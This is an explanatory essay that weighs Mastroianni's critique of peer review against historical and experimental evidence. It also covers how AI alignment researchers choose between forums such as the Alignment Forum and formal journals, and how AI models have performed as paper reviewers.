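# Mastroianni's "The rise and fall of peer review" and the debate over publishing alignment research on forums or in journals

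## How journals came to require peer review, and why alignment research went to forums (to 2022)

In December 2022 the psychologist Adam Mastroianni published *The rise and fall of peer review* in his newsletter, Experimental History. He argued that peer review, in which experts check papers before journals publish them, was a roughly sixty-year experiment that had failed. The question mattered to people who work on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend), because many of them already published on web forums without peer review and had argued for years about whether that was wise.

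### The steps of peer review

Peer review here means that outside experts assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. The authors submit a manuscript, often listing scientists they suggest as reviewers and others they want excluded. An editor reads it first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it to a few specialists, who write reports on its merits and faults without pay. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for revisions, which the reviewers may check before the final decision. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows the other's identity.

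According to American Scientist's *A Troubled Tradition*, peer review is meant to keep substandard work out of print and to help authors improve their manuscripts. A journal could help authors improve their work even if it failed to keep bad papers out, so evidence that review filters poorly does not settle whether it is worth having.

Machine learning, the field nearest to alignment, relies on conferences more than journals. The big ones, such as NeurIPS, take submissions by a fixed deadline and decide a few months later, which leaves less room for long revisions than at a journal. Most authors post a preprint, a copy of the paper on a public server such as arXiv, before review or without seeking it at all. Public criticism of a paper after it is posted, through comments, votes or commissioned reports, is called post-publication review.

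### From optional advice to requirement

Henry Oldenburg, who founded the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in London in 1665, rarely sought outside opinions and mostly printed what interested him. A popular story nevertheless credits him with starting peer review by asking experts which papers to print. Melinda Baldwin, a historian and the author of *In Referees We Trust?* (2026), rejects this story. Her encyclopedia article *Peer Review* (2020) traces it to a 1971 paper by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters. Some eighteenth-century learned societies vetted what was published under their names to protect their reputations and keep out sedition and heresy, but members in good standing could expect easy approval.

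A role closer to the modern referee's appeared in 1831, when William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society report on each paper submitted to the *Transactions*, and that the Society publish their signed reports. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper, disagreed vehemently about it and struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon gave up on publishing reports but kept collecting them as confidential advice on what to print, and authors never saw them. By the end of the century, with scientists complaining about the number of bad papers, the referee's role had begun to shift from advising editors to protecting the quality of the scientific literature as a whole.

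Yet refereeing stayed optional for another half century or more. The editors of *Nature* and other commercial journals had regular issues to fill and preferred to decide for themselves what to publish. The French Académie des Sciences chose not to use referees for its *Comptes rendus*, founded in 1835, because it wanted to publish quickly. Baldwin calls this a logistical choice and finds that nobody thought less of a journal for not using referees.

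This explains a famous quarrel that Baldwin retells in a 2017 article, also titled *In referees we trust?* In 1936 the editor of the American journal *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein a critical referee's report on his paper about gravitational waves. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the manuscript to specialists, and took the paper elsewhere. He was used to German journals, where editors such as Max Planck judged papers themselves, and *Physical Review* had printed his previous submission, the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paper on quantum mechanics, without sending it to a referee. The journal did not make refereeing every paper its official policy until the 1960s. *Nature* did not referee papers systematically until 1973, as she told The Scholarly Kitchen in *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018).

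After the Second World War, government money produced more papers than editors could read, so they sent some to outside reviewers. But the extra work does not explain why scientists came to regard unreviewed work as illegitimate, which Baldwin attributes to American politics. By the mid-1970s the economy was in trouble, and three members of Congress were attacking grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) as frivolous. One of them, John Conlan, called its refereeing a sham and demanded the full reports with the reviewers' names. At six days of hearings in July 1975, scientists and officials defended review by colleagues as indispensable, and one witness called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method.'" The NSF agreed to show applicants their full reports and to give referees more weight, but it kept the reviewers' names secret. Congress dropped the proposals for closer oversight.

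In the same years, "peer review", a term from medicine and grant committees, replaced "refereeing". Baldwin thinks the change mattered because the new term implies that only an author's expert peers may judge the work. American scientists began to distrust journals without systematic review, which put pressure on foreign editors. *The Lancet* complained in 1989 that Americans expected far too much of peer review, but it used more and more referees anyway, for fear of losing American authors and readers. By the 1990s few journals anywhere went without systematic review. The hearings concerned grants, though, and Baldwin's carefully worded argument that they also changed journals rests largely on timing and on remarks like *The Lancet*'s.

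Mastroianni is right on his main point, that universal peer review is recent and a great deal of celebrated science was published without it. Like Baldwin, he cites government funding and the flood of papers as causes. But the start date of his "sixty-year experiment" fits *Physical Review* much better than *Nature* or *The Lancet*, and some British societies had used referees since the nineteenth century. Because adoption was spread over 150 years, there is no clean before-and-after comparison, although someone could in principle compare journals that adopted review early with those that adopted it late. Editors such as Planck also filtered papers before review became universal.

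A larger complication is that Mastroianni tests peer review against the hypothesis that "science will be better off if we have someone check every paper", while Baldwin describes other purposes. According to Baldwin, editors adopted review to share out their work, and American scientists defended it to keep legislators from choosing their projects. It served that second purpose rather well. Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen that protecting scientists' autonomy is an underappreciated function of review, but agreed that scientists now ask too much of referees.

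### The case for forums

LessWrong, the public forum of the rationalist community (a loose movement devoted to reasoning better), has no referees. Anyone with an account can publish a post, and readers vote it up or down and criticize it in public comments. In 2017 Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor known for work in decision theory, argued there that this system works better than review before publication.

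Dai was answering academics who said that without peer review they would drown in papers by cranks and incompetents. He explained that on LessWrong he can easily judge a post in his own specialty, and he comments if it interests him. For other posts, he uses the votes and other people's comments to decide whether to read further. Every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, and only one has to notice that something is promising to draw in the rest. Careless criticism can also hurt a critic's reputation because it appears under the critic's name, unlike an anonymous referee's report. Dai concluded that forums are better both at filtering out bad work and at directing attention to good work.

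An unusual paper is much more likely to gain support if only one reader has to see its worth. Suppose, for illustration, that each specialist independently has a 30% chance of doing so. A journal that requires both of its two referees to approve would accept the paper 9% of the time, but if ten specialists read it on a forum, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 97%. Bad papers also benefit. If each reader has a 5% chance of mistaking a worthless post for a promising one, at least one of ten readers will do so 40% of the time, while both referees will do so only 0.25% of the time. The forum figures depend on ten specialists reading each post. The extra mistakes may be tolerable on a forum, since checking a post takes other readers only a few minutes and they can point out the error in the comments.

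Several replies to Dai addressed this. One academic said that academics had given up on sorting out cranks because it takes so much effort, and that he had given up on LessWrong too. Dai suggested that busy people read only what others had already voted up, which helps them but leaves the first sorting to somebody else. Another commenter said that two anonymous reviewers had once found important flaws in an article of his. He thought they might have ignored it if he had simply posted it, whereas the journal made them look for faults and write a couple of pages each. Dai's argument does not solve this problem, because votes and volunteer comments can pick out work that people already find interesting but oblige nobody to read the rest closely.

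A third commenter said that posting an idea and hearing nothing back is discouraging, and that many people want the reward of publications and citations. Dai admitted that status motivated him too. He still feared that a community that rewarded academic publication would gradually adopt academia's bad incentives, and he wanted funders to support institutions with different cultures rather than require everyone to publish in academic venues. He also conceded that online discussion probably works as well as it does partly because no money is at stake. His evidence throughout came from his own experience of one site.

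### The Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team reasoned in much the same way when it built a separate site for technical alignment research. The Alignment Forum opened in beta in July 2018 and officially on 29 October, replacing a smaller forum from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and that pays for much alignment research. The founders wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal. With the internet available, they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review, by which they meant review after publication. They also wanted one place for conversations that were scattered across laboratory blogs and personal sites. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing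 the new AI Alignment Forum*, named helping newcomers start research as a core goal.

The forum has always been less open than LessWrong. Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". Only members, some 50 to 100 people, can post and comment directly. Everything they write also appears on LessWrong, where anyone may respond, and members can promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum. The team explained in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that working professionally on alignment is not enough to become a member, and that people usually join only after several existing members are excited by their work. The forum therefore has gatekeepers, but they control only how prominent a post is, because a post they decline stays public on LessWrong.

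It was hard to find out how to become a member of the Alignment Forum. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, described applying three times without an answer. The student had co-written a long survey of the field for the forum, but a co-author who was a member had to post it and handle the comments. A member of the forum's team apologised and explained that being a member is more like being a curator than an author, and that the team used applications as background when choosing whom to invite. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum. The student accepted the need for a high bar but pointed out that anyone may submit to a conference, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into a conference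 than a post onto the forum. In August 2021 the forum introduced a small editorial process that let non-members submit directly, with a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a refusal.

### Calls for more formal venues

Earlier in 2021, another contributor had called for full peer review in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, complaining that forum posts rarely got deep feedback and that reviewers at machine-learning conferences seldom judged a paper by what it did for alignment. Careful criticism happened in private Google documents, where other readers could not see it. The proposed journal would draw editors from the main research groups, require authors to explain how their work helps to align AI, and publish signed reviews beside each paper.

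Most objections concerned prestige and timing. One commenter argued that a journal exists mainly to certify quality, which a new and obscure one cannot do, and that mainstream conferences were becoming friendlier to safety papers. He estimated that about two great papers a year could not get into top venues, and thought a journal would make sense when that number passed twenty a year, perhaps in one and a half to three years. Another feared that a separate journal would further isolate alignment from the rest of AI research. The proposer answered that the journal could take extended versions of conference papers, so researchers would not have to choose between the two. No such journal opened until the Alignment Journal in 2026.

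In August 2022, a forum contributor made a more modest request, that colleagues also put many of their posts on arXiv. The work would then appear in Google Scholar, where it could collect citations and reach researchers who never visit the forums, though it would still not be peer reviewed. A former research consultant who had compiled evidence summaries for government and industry added that these almost always left out work missing from such indexes. The contributor estimated that submission could take less than an hour, but one author logged 89 hours turning a post into a paper. arXiv's moderators can also reject submissions. They twice refused one interpretability researcher's well-regarded analysis, first when he sent it as a plain PDF of his blog post and again, without giving a reason, after he had it typeset like a conference paper.

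## The essay's evidence that peer review fails, and how it holds up

In *The rise and fall of peer review*, Mastroianni starts with the long-run record of science. He cites an estimate that scientists together spend 15,000 years reviewing papers every year, and argues that something that takes so much time should have an obvious effect, but he can't find one. Research productivity has been flat or falling for decades in many fields, new ideas are slow to displace old ones, and many published findings don't hold up when other scientists repeat the work. Scientists who compare Nobel-winning discoveries rate those from before the spread of peer review as highly as the later ones, or higher.

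Mastroianni admits that the comparison is "all confounded" because so much else changed after the Second World War. He concludes that nobody knows whether peer review helped, and that this amounts to failure given the resources it takes. But the confounding weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, since a decline with other causes could easily hide a real benefit. He also points to the shortage of Nobel prizes for work from the 1990s and 2000s, but this may partly reflect how long the prize committees wait.

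Mastroianni blames reviewers for papers that are dull and hard to read, a complaint that can be checked against earlier years. Dan Elton's *A Defense of Peer Review* shows readability scores for abstracts from 1881 to 2015. The scores were already falling on average before most journals used reviewers, so reviewers didn't start the problem, though they may have made it worse.

### Planted errors

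Mastroianni has stronger evidence from experiments in which researchers put deliberate errors into a paper, send it to a journal's reviewers and count how many errors the reviewers report. In the three studies he cites, reviewers caught 30%, 25% and 29% of the major flaws.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found. William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test that year at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, using an invented manuscript.

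The largest trial was again at the *BMJ*. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. Only some reviewers received training after the first paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues published the detailed error counts in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), and *Keep calm and carry on* gives the number of reviewers for each paper.

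| Journal and trial | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 | 34% |
| *BMJ*, 2004 and 2008 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 in each of three papers | 29%, 30% and 33% |

Elton lists four "independent" studies with rates of 25%, 15%, 29% and 34%. There is probably less evidence than this suggests, because the 2004 and 2008 papers report the same trial. His 15% also looks like a mistake. Untrained reviewers in the 2004 paper found an average of 2.13 major errors in the second manuscript. That is 15% of all 14 planted errors, but only nine of those were major, so the rate for major errors is 24%.

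Journals normally use more than one reviewer, and together they should catch more errors. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of catching a given major error, two reviewers would catch about 50% of such errors (1 − 0.71 × 0.71), and three would catch about 64%.

Real reviewers would do worse, because some errors are easy for everyone to catch and others are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 50% chance of being caught, and half are hard, with an 8% chance. The average is still 29%, but two reviewers now catch only 45% of the errors and three catch 55%, because each additional reviewer mostly finds the same easy errors. Schroter and colleagues (2008) saw some of this pattern. Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers, and the authors warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context.

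These counts probably understate how many errors reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in the *BMJ*'s eight-error test. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked her to. She suspects that many other reviewers also wrote a quick paragraph rejecting the paper and went back to work. Schroter and colleagues (2004) concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a manuscript.

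An editor needs a sound recommendation more than a full list of faults, and the reviewers were better at making recommendations. The second *BMJ* manuscript had nine major errors and deserved rejection. Untrained reviewers named fewer than a quarter of those errors, but 76% advised rejecting the paper, which still leaves about one in four who did not. Reviewers who did not advise rejecting the papers had also found fewer errors, so they were not all just saving time.

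Training helped a little. Trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained ones in the second paper, but the advantage was no longer clear six months later. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* estimates the gain at about half an error, with low certainty.

Elton's main objection is that all the detection rates come from two medical journals, whose reviewers may be unusually short of time. But reviewers did not do much better in studies from elsewhere in medicine. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers spotted only a fifth of the genuine reporting deficiencies in randomised trials. In a 2016 trial at an orthopaedic journal, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige*, 87% of reviewers recommended a paper when they could see its prestigious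 authors' names and 68% when they could not. Both groups found about the same number of errors. None of these results is a good guide to how often a reviewer of machine-learning papers would notice a faulty proof or a missing baseline.

### Fraud

Mastroianni regards published fraud as "knock-down" proof that review doesn't work. He writes that nearly every story about scientific fraud begins with a paper that passed review, and that we never hear of a professor losing a job for trying to submit a fake one.

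We would rarely hear about a fraud that peer review stopped. When a reviewer distrusts a paper and recommends rejection, the editor turns it down and no public record remains. Published frauds show that review misses some fakes, but we can't work out what fraction it misses without knowing how many it stops.

Mastroianni says reviewers miss problems because they almost never look at the data, and this explanation is sound. He mentions an editor who started asking authors for their raw data after they had submitted. Half of them withdrew their papers instead, and the editor suspected that some of the data had never existed. Mastroianni uses the story to show how bad the literature is, but it also suggests that a journal can keep out suspicious papers with little effort by asking for the raw data.

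He also cites the paper linking vaccines to autism. Peer review failed to stop a prestigious journal from publishing it, and later criticism did not get it retracted for twelve years. Elton makes a related complaint that fraud in Alzheimer's research misdirected hundreds of millions in funding before anyone corrected the record.

### How scientists treat reviews

Scientists may say they value peer review just to be polite, so Mastroianni then looks at what they do. When a journal rejects a paper, the authors usually send the same paper to another journal. Most journals never publish the reviews, and hardly anyone asks to see them. Scientists also read preprints, use survey data and listen to conference talks without waiting for peer review.

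The first point has some support. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, reports in *A Flawed Process at the Heart of Science and Journals* (2006) that his predecessor, Stephen Lock, followed up papers the journal had rejected. Lock found that most were published elsewhere and that most authors had ignored the reviewers' suggestions. Rejection at one journal therefore delays a bad paper more than it stops it. But Elton cites a 2008 survey of 3,040 scientists in which 90% agreed that review had improved their work. Both findings can be true, since people can remember the comments that helped them and still ignore most of the rest.

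A sensible author would also resubmit a paper unchanged if reviews were informative but noisy. If another pair of reviewers might well accept the paper, trying them takes less work than three months of new experiments. So the habit shows that authors don't trust any single decision, which is weaker than Mastroianni's conclusion that "peer review adds nothing".

His point about secrecy is slightly out of date. *eLife*, the BMC journals and the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR now publish reviews, as Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) note in *The present and future of peer review*.

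The popularity of preprints is harder to dismiss. Economists cite working papers and count them in promotion decisions, and experts evidently feel able to judge unreviewed work in their own area. Yet Aczel and colleagues report that many preprints attract no comments. Most authors also know that referees will later read their preprints, so scientists' trust in preprints doesn't show how careful authors would be without peer review.

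### Evidence that review improves papers

Mastroianni concentrates on whether review keeps out bad work and says little about whether it improves published papers. Elton's main evidence that it does is a 1994 study at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which found that manuscripts improved on 34 of 35 measures of quality after the journal had worked on them. The biggest gains were in how authors discussed the limits and implications of their work and in their use of confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a measurement is. Authors have good reason to leave faults like these in, since a modest conclusion with wide error bars is less appealing.

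However, the journal's editors had also worked on these papers, so the reviewers can't be credited with all of the improvement. The study covered only papers that one well-staffed journal went on to publish, and it measured how well authors reported their work, not whether their findings were correct.

Comparisons of preprints with their published versions find smaller effects. Elton cites research in which the reviewed versions had clearer abstracts and better descriptions of methods. Aczel and colleagues say that such studies typically find only minor changes, which suggests to them that review makes little difference. Both can be true if review usually makes papers slightly better. These comparisons also miss two possible effects of review. Authors may take more care because they expect it, and it may keep some papers from being published.

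Randomised trials offer stronger evidence, and Aczel and colleagues describe a review of 24 in which changes aimed at reviewers improved quality only slightly, while most of these changes slowed the process. In another review, of 22 trials, adding a statistical reviewer produced the largest improvement, which is encouraging for specialised checks by people with the relevant skill. But these trials compare one form of peer review with another, so they don't show what would happen if a journal stopped reviewing altogether.

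Thirteen researchers wrote the 2025 *PNAS* article, and they disagree about whether to abolish peer review. They cite Mastroianni's essay and say that such doubts deserve a hearing, but they want many more trials. They point out that researchers have no agreed standard for a good review, which makes success hard to measure.

### Choosing between papers

Reviewers also decide what gets into a journal, and they often disagree. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Agreement was no higher in the natural sciences than in the humanities.

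The best experiments on this come from machine learning, the field to which alignment researchers usually submit. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS was more than five times larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 882 papers, each reviewed by two committees that did not know about the duplication. Both committees accepted 99 of the papers, neither accepted 580, and they split on the other 203, or 23%.

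The committees disagreed on 23% of papers overall, but each rejected roughly half of the 200 or so papers that the other accepted. Most of their agreement was about what to reject. If both had drawn lots at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of papers. Mastroianni quotes his undergraduate adviser's view that publishing is a lottery. That is a fair description for borderline papers, but Mastroianni's gloss that it is "no better than chance" goes too far.

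The committees disagreed more about the top papers. At least one committee chose 51 papers for a talk or a special mention, but both chose only three of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. They also found no clear change since 2014, so the field's growth had not obviously made reviewing less consistent.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

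*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *f* is the quality all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous that reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they removed the general generosity, the variance due to shared quality was 1.28 and the variance due to personal opinion was 1.27. About half of what distinguishes one score from another is therefore something other reviewers would not see. This may not be carelessness. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, people who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

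Two committees can agree and both be wrong, as Cortes and Lawrence emphasise. If both accepted papers for having long reference lists, they would agree perfectly. To see whether the 2014 reviewers had chosen well, the pair looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers (0.05), but among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens the correlation. But if Mastroianni is right that science depends on its best work, failing to recognise that work is a review process's most serious fault.

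Evidence from economics is more favourable to peer review. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, followed nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading journals and found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted later citations. Referees seemed to be hard on well-published authors, whose papers later received many more citations than others with equally good reports, though the authors' fame may also explain the extra citations.

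Citation counts are ambiguous evidence in every study that relies on them. A citation shows that another author found a paper worth mentioning, perhaps because the topic was fashionable or the claim was wrong. Elton describes how thousands of papers on cold fusion followed a result that did not hold up. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations also leave out uses in industry, policy and teaching. Citations are also weak evidence of whether a paper's results are true.

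Newer data on machine learning peer review come from modelling rather than a third experiment. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2025 by simulating a second committee. With three reviewers per paper, its simulated disagreement matches the 23% that NeurIPS measured in 2021. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that the same score can mean different chances of acceptance in different areas. Comparing scores with a colleague in computer vision may therefore mislead an alignment researcher.

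### AI reviewers

Conferences have begun to test whether AI can help with peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that ICML ran that year. NeurIPS and EMNLP also set up their own experiments.

The most careful comparison of an AI model with human experts comes from The Unjournal, which pays specialists to evaluate economics and social-science working papers in public. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, using a single prompt and the same rating criteria the experts used. After a correction for the number of human raters, the model's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with an individual expert's, compared with 0.43 between two experts. Both figures are quite uncertain because the sample was so small, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 Pro.

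The model was about as good as one more expert at giving a numerical rating, but less reliable at explaining it. On some papers it raised nearly all the concerns the experts shared, and on others it missed important ones. It also avoided extreme ratings, which is a problem if the aim is to find exceptional papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three AI models rated accepted ICLR papers above rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, they did not rate papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters.

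*APRES* (2026) reports that AI committees disagree with one another significantly less than the NeurIPS committees did. But models may agree because they share the same preferences. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers from different model families all favoured papers written by AI. When people judged 15 pairs in which the AI scores differed most, they preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33%.

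Models with shared tastes may also miss the same errors. If three models overlook the same flaws, running all three catches no more than running one, and they won't reach the 64% calculated earlier. A model's agreement with human experts doesn't measure how many errors it finds, because the experts miss so many themselves. A planted-error trial like the *BMJ*'s would be a more direct test.

AI has already lowered the price of a review. Klotzbücher and colleagues put the cost of a review by a strong model at several dollars per paper, so even a forum with no editors could get every post read critically, including those no volunteer wants to read.

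## Would science do better without the filter? The argument and the replies, 2022 to 2024

Even if reviewers miss most errors, catching a few could be better than catching none, so Mastroianni needs more than the error counts to show that science would improve without peer review. He argues that a weak check is worse than none because readers trust it too much, that bad papers do science little harm, and that the prospect of review makes authors timid and their papers unreadable.

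How much Mastroianni has to prove depends on what he is proposing. At the end of *The rise and fall of peer review*, he declares the experiment over ("We're done, everybody!"), and Elton took him to mean that science should abolish review. But two weeks after publishing the essay, in *The dance of the naked emperors*, Mastroianni called it "an argument against scientific monoculture". He doubts that any single way of publishing is best for everyone, so he tells scientists who benefit from review to keep using it and the rest to try something else. When he saw a draft of Elton's article in 2024, he replied that he had never proposed that everyone switch to uploading PDFs, and that "what I really object to is universal systems".

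This milder position is easier to defend, but some of his arguments go well beyond it. If a journal's approval does more harm than good, journals should stop giving it, even to authors who like the system.

### The beef inspector

Mastroianni asks readers to imagine that the Food and Drug Administration inspects beef by sending a man called Gary to sniff it. Gary finds a few bad batches and puts an "inspected" sticker on everything else. Mastroianni says this is worse than having no inspector, because the sticker makes people think they are safe. His real example is the paper linking vaccines to autism, and he asks how many children missed their shots because a journal had approved that paper.

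An invented example helps show when this argument works. Suppose authors submit 100 papers to a journal, half of them flawed, and reviewers reject 30% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones. The journal publishes 45 sound papers and 35 flawed ones, so the share of sound papers rises from 50% to about 56%. If the 20 rejected papers then go to a second journal with the same rejection rates, it accepts 15 of them, mostly flawed, and the share of sound papers among everything published falls to 52%.

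So passing peer review carries some information about a paper, but not much. *What does peer review know?*, a review of the research from New Things Under the Sun, concludes similarly: "It knows a bit!" *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* (Esarey, 2017) simulated several ways of running a journal and found that, under all of them, an average reader would judge most accepted papers to be below the journal's standard.

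Suppose a reader gains one point by acting on a sound paper and loses two by acting on a flawed one. Someone who knows the odds won't act on a paper just because the first journal published it, and so loses nothing. Someone who thinks publication guarantees soundness acts on all 80 papers, gaining 45 points and losing 70, for a net loss of 25. Without review, the same person might have distrusted all 100 papers and lost nothing, or believed them all and lost 50. A weak check like Gary's is therefore worse than no check only for people who would otherwise have been careful.

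Peer review is unlikely to mislead scientists if Mastroianni is right that they privately ignore it, so the argument that it creates false trust has to be about outsiders, such as patients and journalists. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, observe that journalists often treat peer review as both necessary and sufficient for a result to count as serious science. The two philosophers want to abolish review before publication, but they also say there is too little evidence to judge what its guarantee to outsiders is worth. Mastroianni half-jokingly suggests printing a warning on every paper that nobody has really checked whether it is true. A serious version of that label would reduce over-trust without abolishing peer review.

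Branemrys' blog post *Peer Review* (2022) blames readers' expectations. It argues that review was never supposed to certify quality, only to make sure that a paper contained what other scientists needed to discuss it. "Never" is too strong, since scientists were already asking referees to protect the literature by the end of the nineteenth century. The post also argues that review has failed even at supporting discussion, because it is so slow that the discussion has often moved on before the paper appears.

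The stamp is also worth less when reviewers turn away good work. In the invented example, 56% of the published papers are sound, compared with 25% of the papers the first journal rejected. If reviewers rejected sound papers as often as flawed ones, both figures would be 50% and the stamp wouldn't help readers tell them apart. Fourie's *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* formally models a related effect. Good papers that a journal rejects unread raise the average quality of unstamped work, which can make the stamp less valuable even though fewer of the approved papers are flawed.

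### Does bad science matter?

Mastroianni's more ambitious claim is that science is a strong-link problem, meaning that progress depends on the quality of the best work. Food safety is a weak-link problem, because one poisonous meal matters more than any number of excellent ones. He thinks scientists treat research like food by trying to keep out the worst, when they should treat it like music, where people play what they like and ignore the rest. Newton's laws outlasted his recipe for the Philosopher's Stone without any establishment to suppress the recipe.

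*Science is a strong-link problem*, published on Experimental History in April 2023, expanded Mastroianni's argument. He conceded that worse ideas can "soak up resources", that frauds can mislead people for a while, and that sorting good ideas from bad can take longer than a lifetime. He also dismissed large projects that repeat published studies to see how many hold up. He reasoned that if most studies don't matter, it doesn't matter that only 36% of them replicate.

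The economics blog Marginal Revolution endorsed the argument in *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) and shared Max Tabarrok's model of it. In *A model of strong link science and peer review*, Tabarrok assumes that a paper's impact rises much faster than its quality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten papers have qualities from 1 to 10 and that each step up doubles the impact, from 2 for the worst paper to 1,024 for the best. The worst five together supply 3% of the total impact, and the best supplies half.

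Tabarrok concludes that even a perfect filter on the bottom half would barely change average impact, but this doesn't follow. Removing the worst five papers raises average impact from about 205 to 397. If impact equalled quality, the average would rise only from 5.5 to 8, a much smaller proportional increase. Good sorting is therefore more useful in strong-link science for someone with time to read five papers. His stronger point is that review may also remove some of the best papers. Losing the top one in this example would do far more harm than publishing all the bad ones.

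Elton replies that groundbreaking work is nearly always published somewhere, though often a year or more late. *Science* and *Nature* both rejected Kary Mullis's paper on the polymerase chain reaction, the method of copying DNA that won him a Nobel prize, but *Methods in Enzymology* published it. This is reassuring about finished papers, but it doesn't account for work that scientists abandoned because they expected a rejection.

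The strong-link argument also assumes that bad work is easy to ignore, and Elton gives several examples of bad work that took up scientists' time. LK-99 was a material that its discoverers announced online as a room-temperature superconductor. Elton writes that experts almost universally called it junk from the first day, yet laboratories stopped what they were doing to make samples, and theorists published explanations of how it might work. Scientists wrote about 3,200 papers on cold fusion and 500 on polywater, a supposed new form of water. He also cites the Alzheimer's frauds, which wasted years of work as well as money.

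These cases show that bad science can do harm, but they don't all show that review prevents it. The Alzheimer's frauds got past reviewers. LK-99 is better evidence against relying on posted PDFs, though it was debunked quickly, and Elton concedes that open systems may disprove mistakes faster. Even a small chance of a real room-temperature superconductor may also have justified a few weeks of laboratory time. Elton mentions this defence but rejects it, because he thinks the experts' first reactions were enough to go on. Cold fusion is harder for both men to explain. Physicists turned against it within about a year, but some people kept working on it for decades, and neither expert opinion nor open criticism stopped them.

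Other critics doubted that the division into strong and weak links fits science at all. Daily Nous' *What's So Bad About "Bad" Philosophy?* (2023) put the question to philosophers. Barry Lam, a commenter, thought bad physics was fairly harmless because nobody will calculate a trajectory with crystals, whereas people do treat themselves based on bad medical science. A graduate student pointed out that philosophers have to answer earlier papers on a subject before adding anything, so a bad paper can take up everyone's time for years. The student suspected that strict reviewing was partly to blame, because reviewers insist on those answers. Another commenter noted that music has plenty of gatekeepers too, because studios and concert halls have limited room and somebody has to choose who gets it, whether or not bad songs do harm.

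Some of Mastroianni's readers objected that much of science isn't a search for breakthroughs. In the comments under the 2023 Experimental History essay, one reader described using research papers at work to answer small empirical questions. For that reader, science is an "average-level problem", and more reliable ordinary studies would be more useful than another new theory. This is also a reply to Mastroianni's dismissal of replication projects, since a doctor choosing between two common drugs needs to know whether the ordinary trials are reliable.

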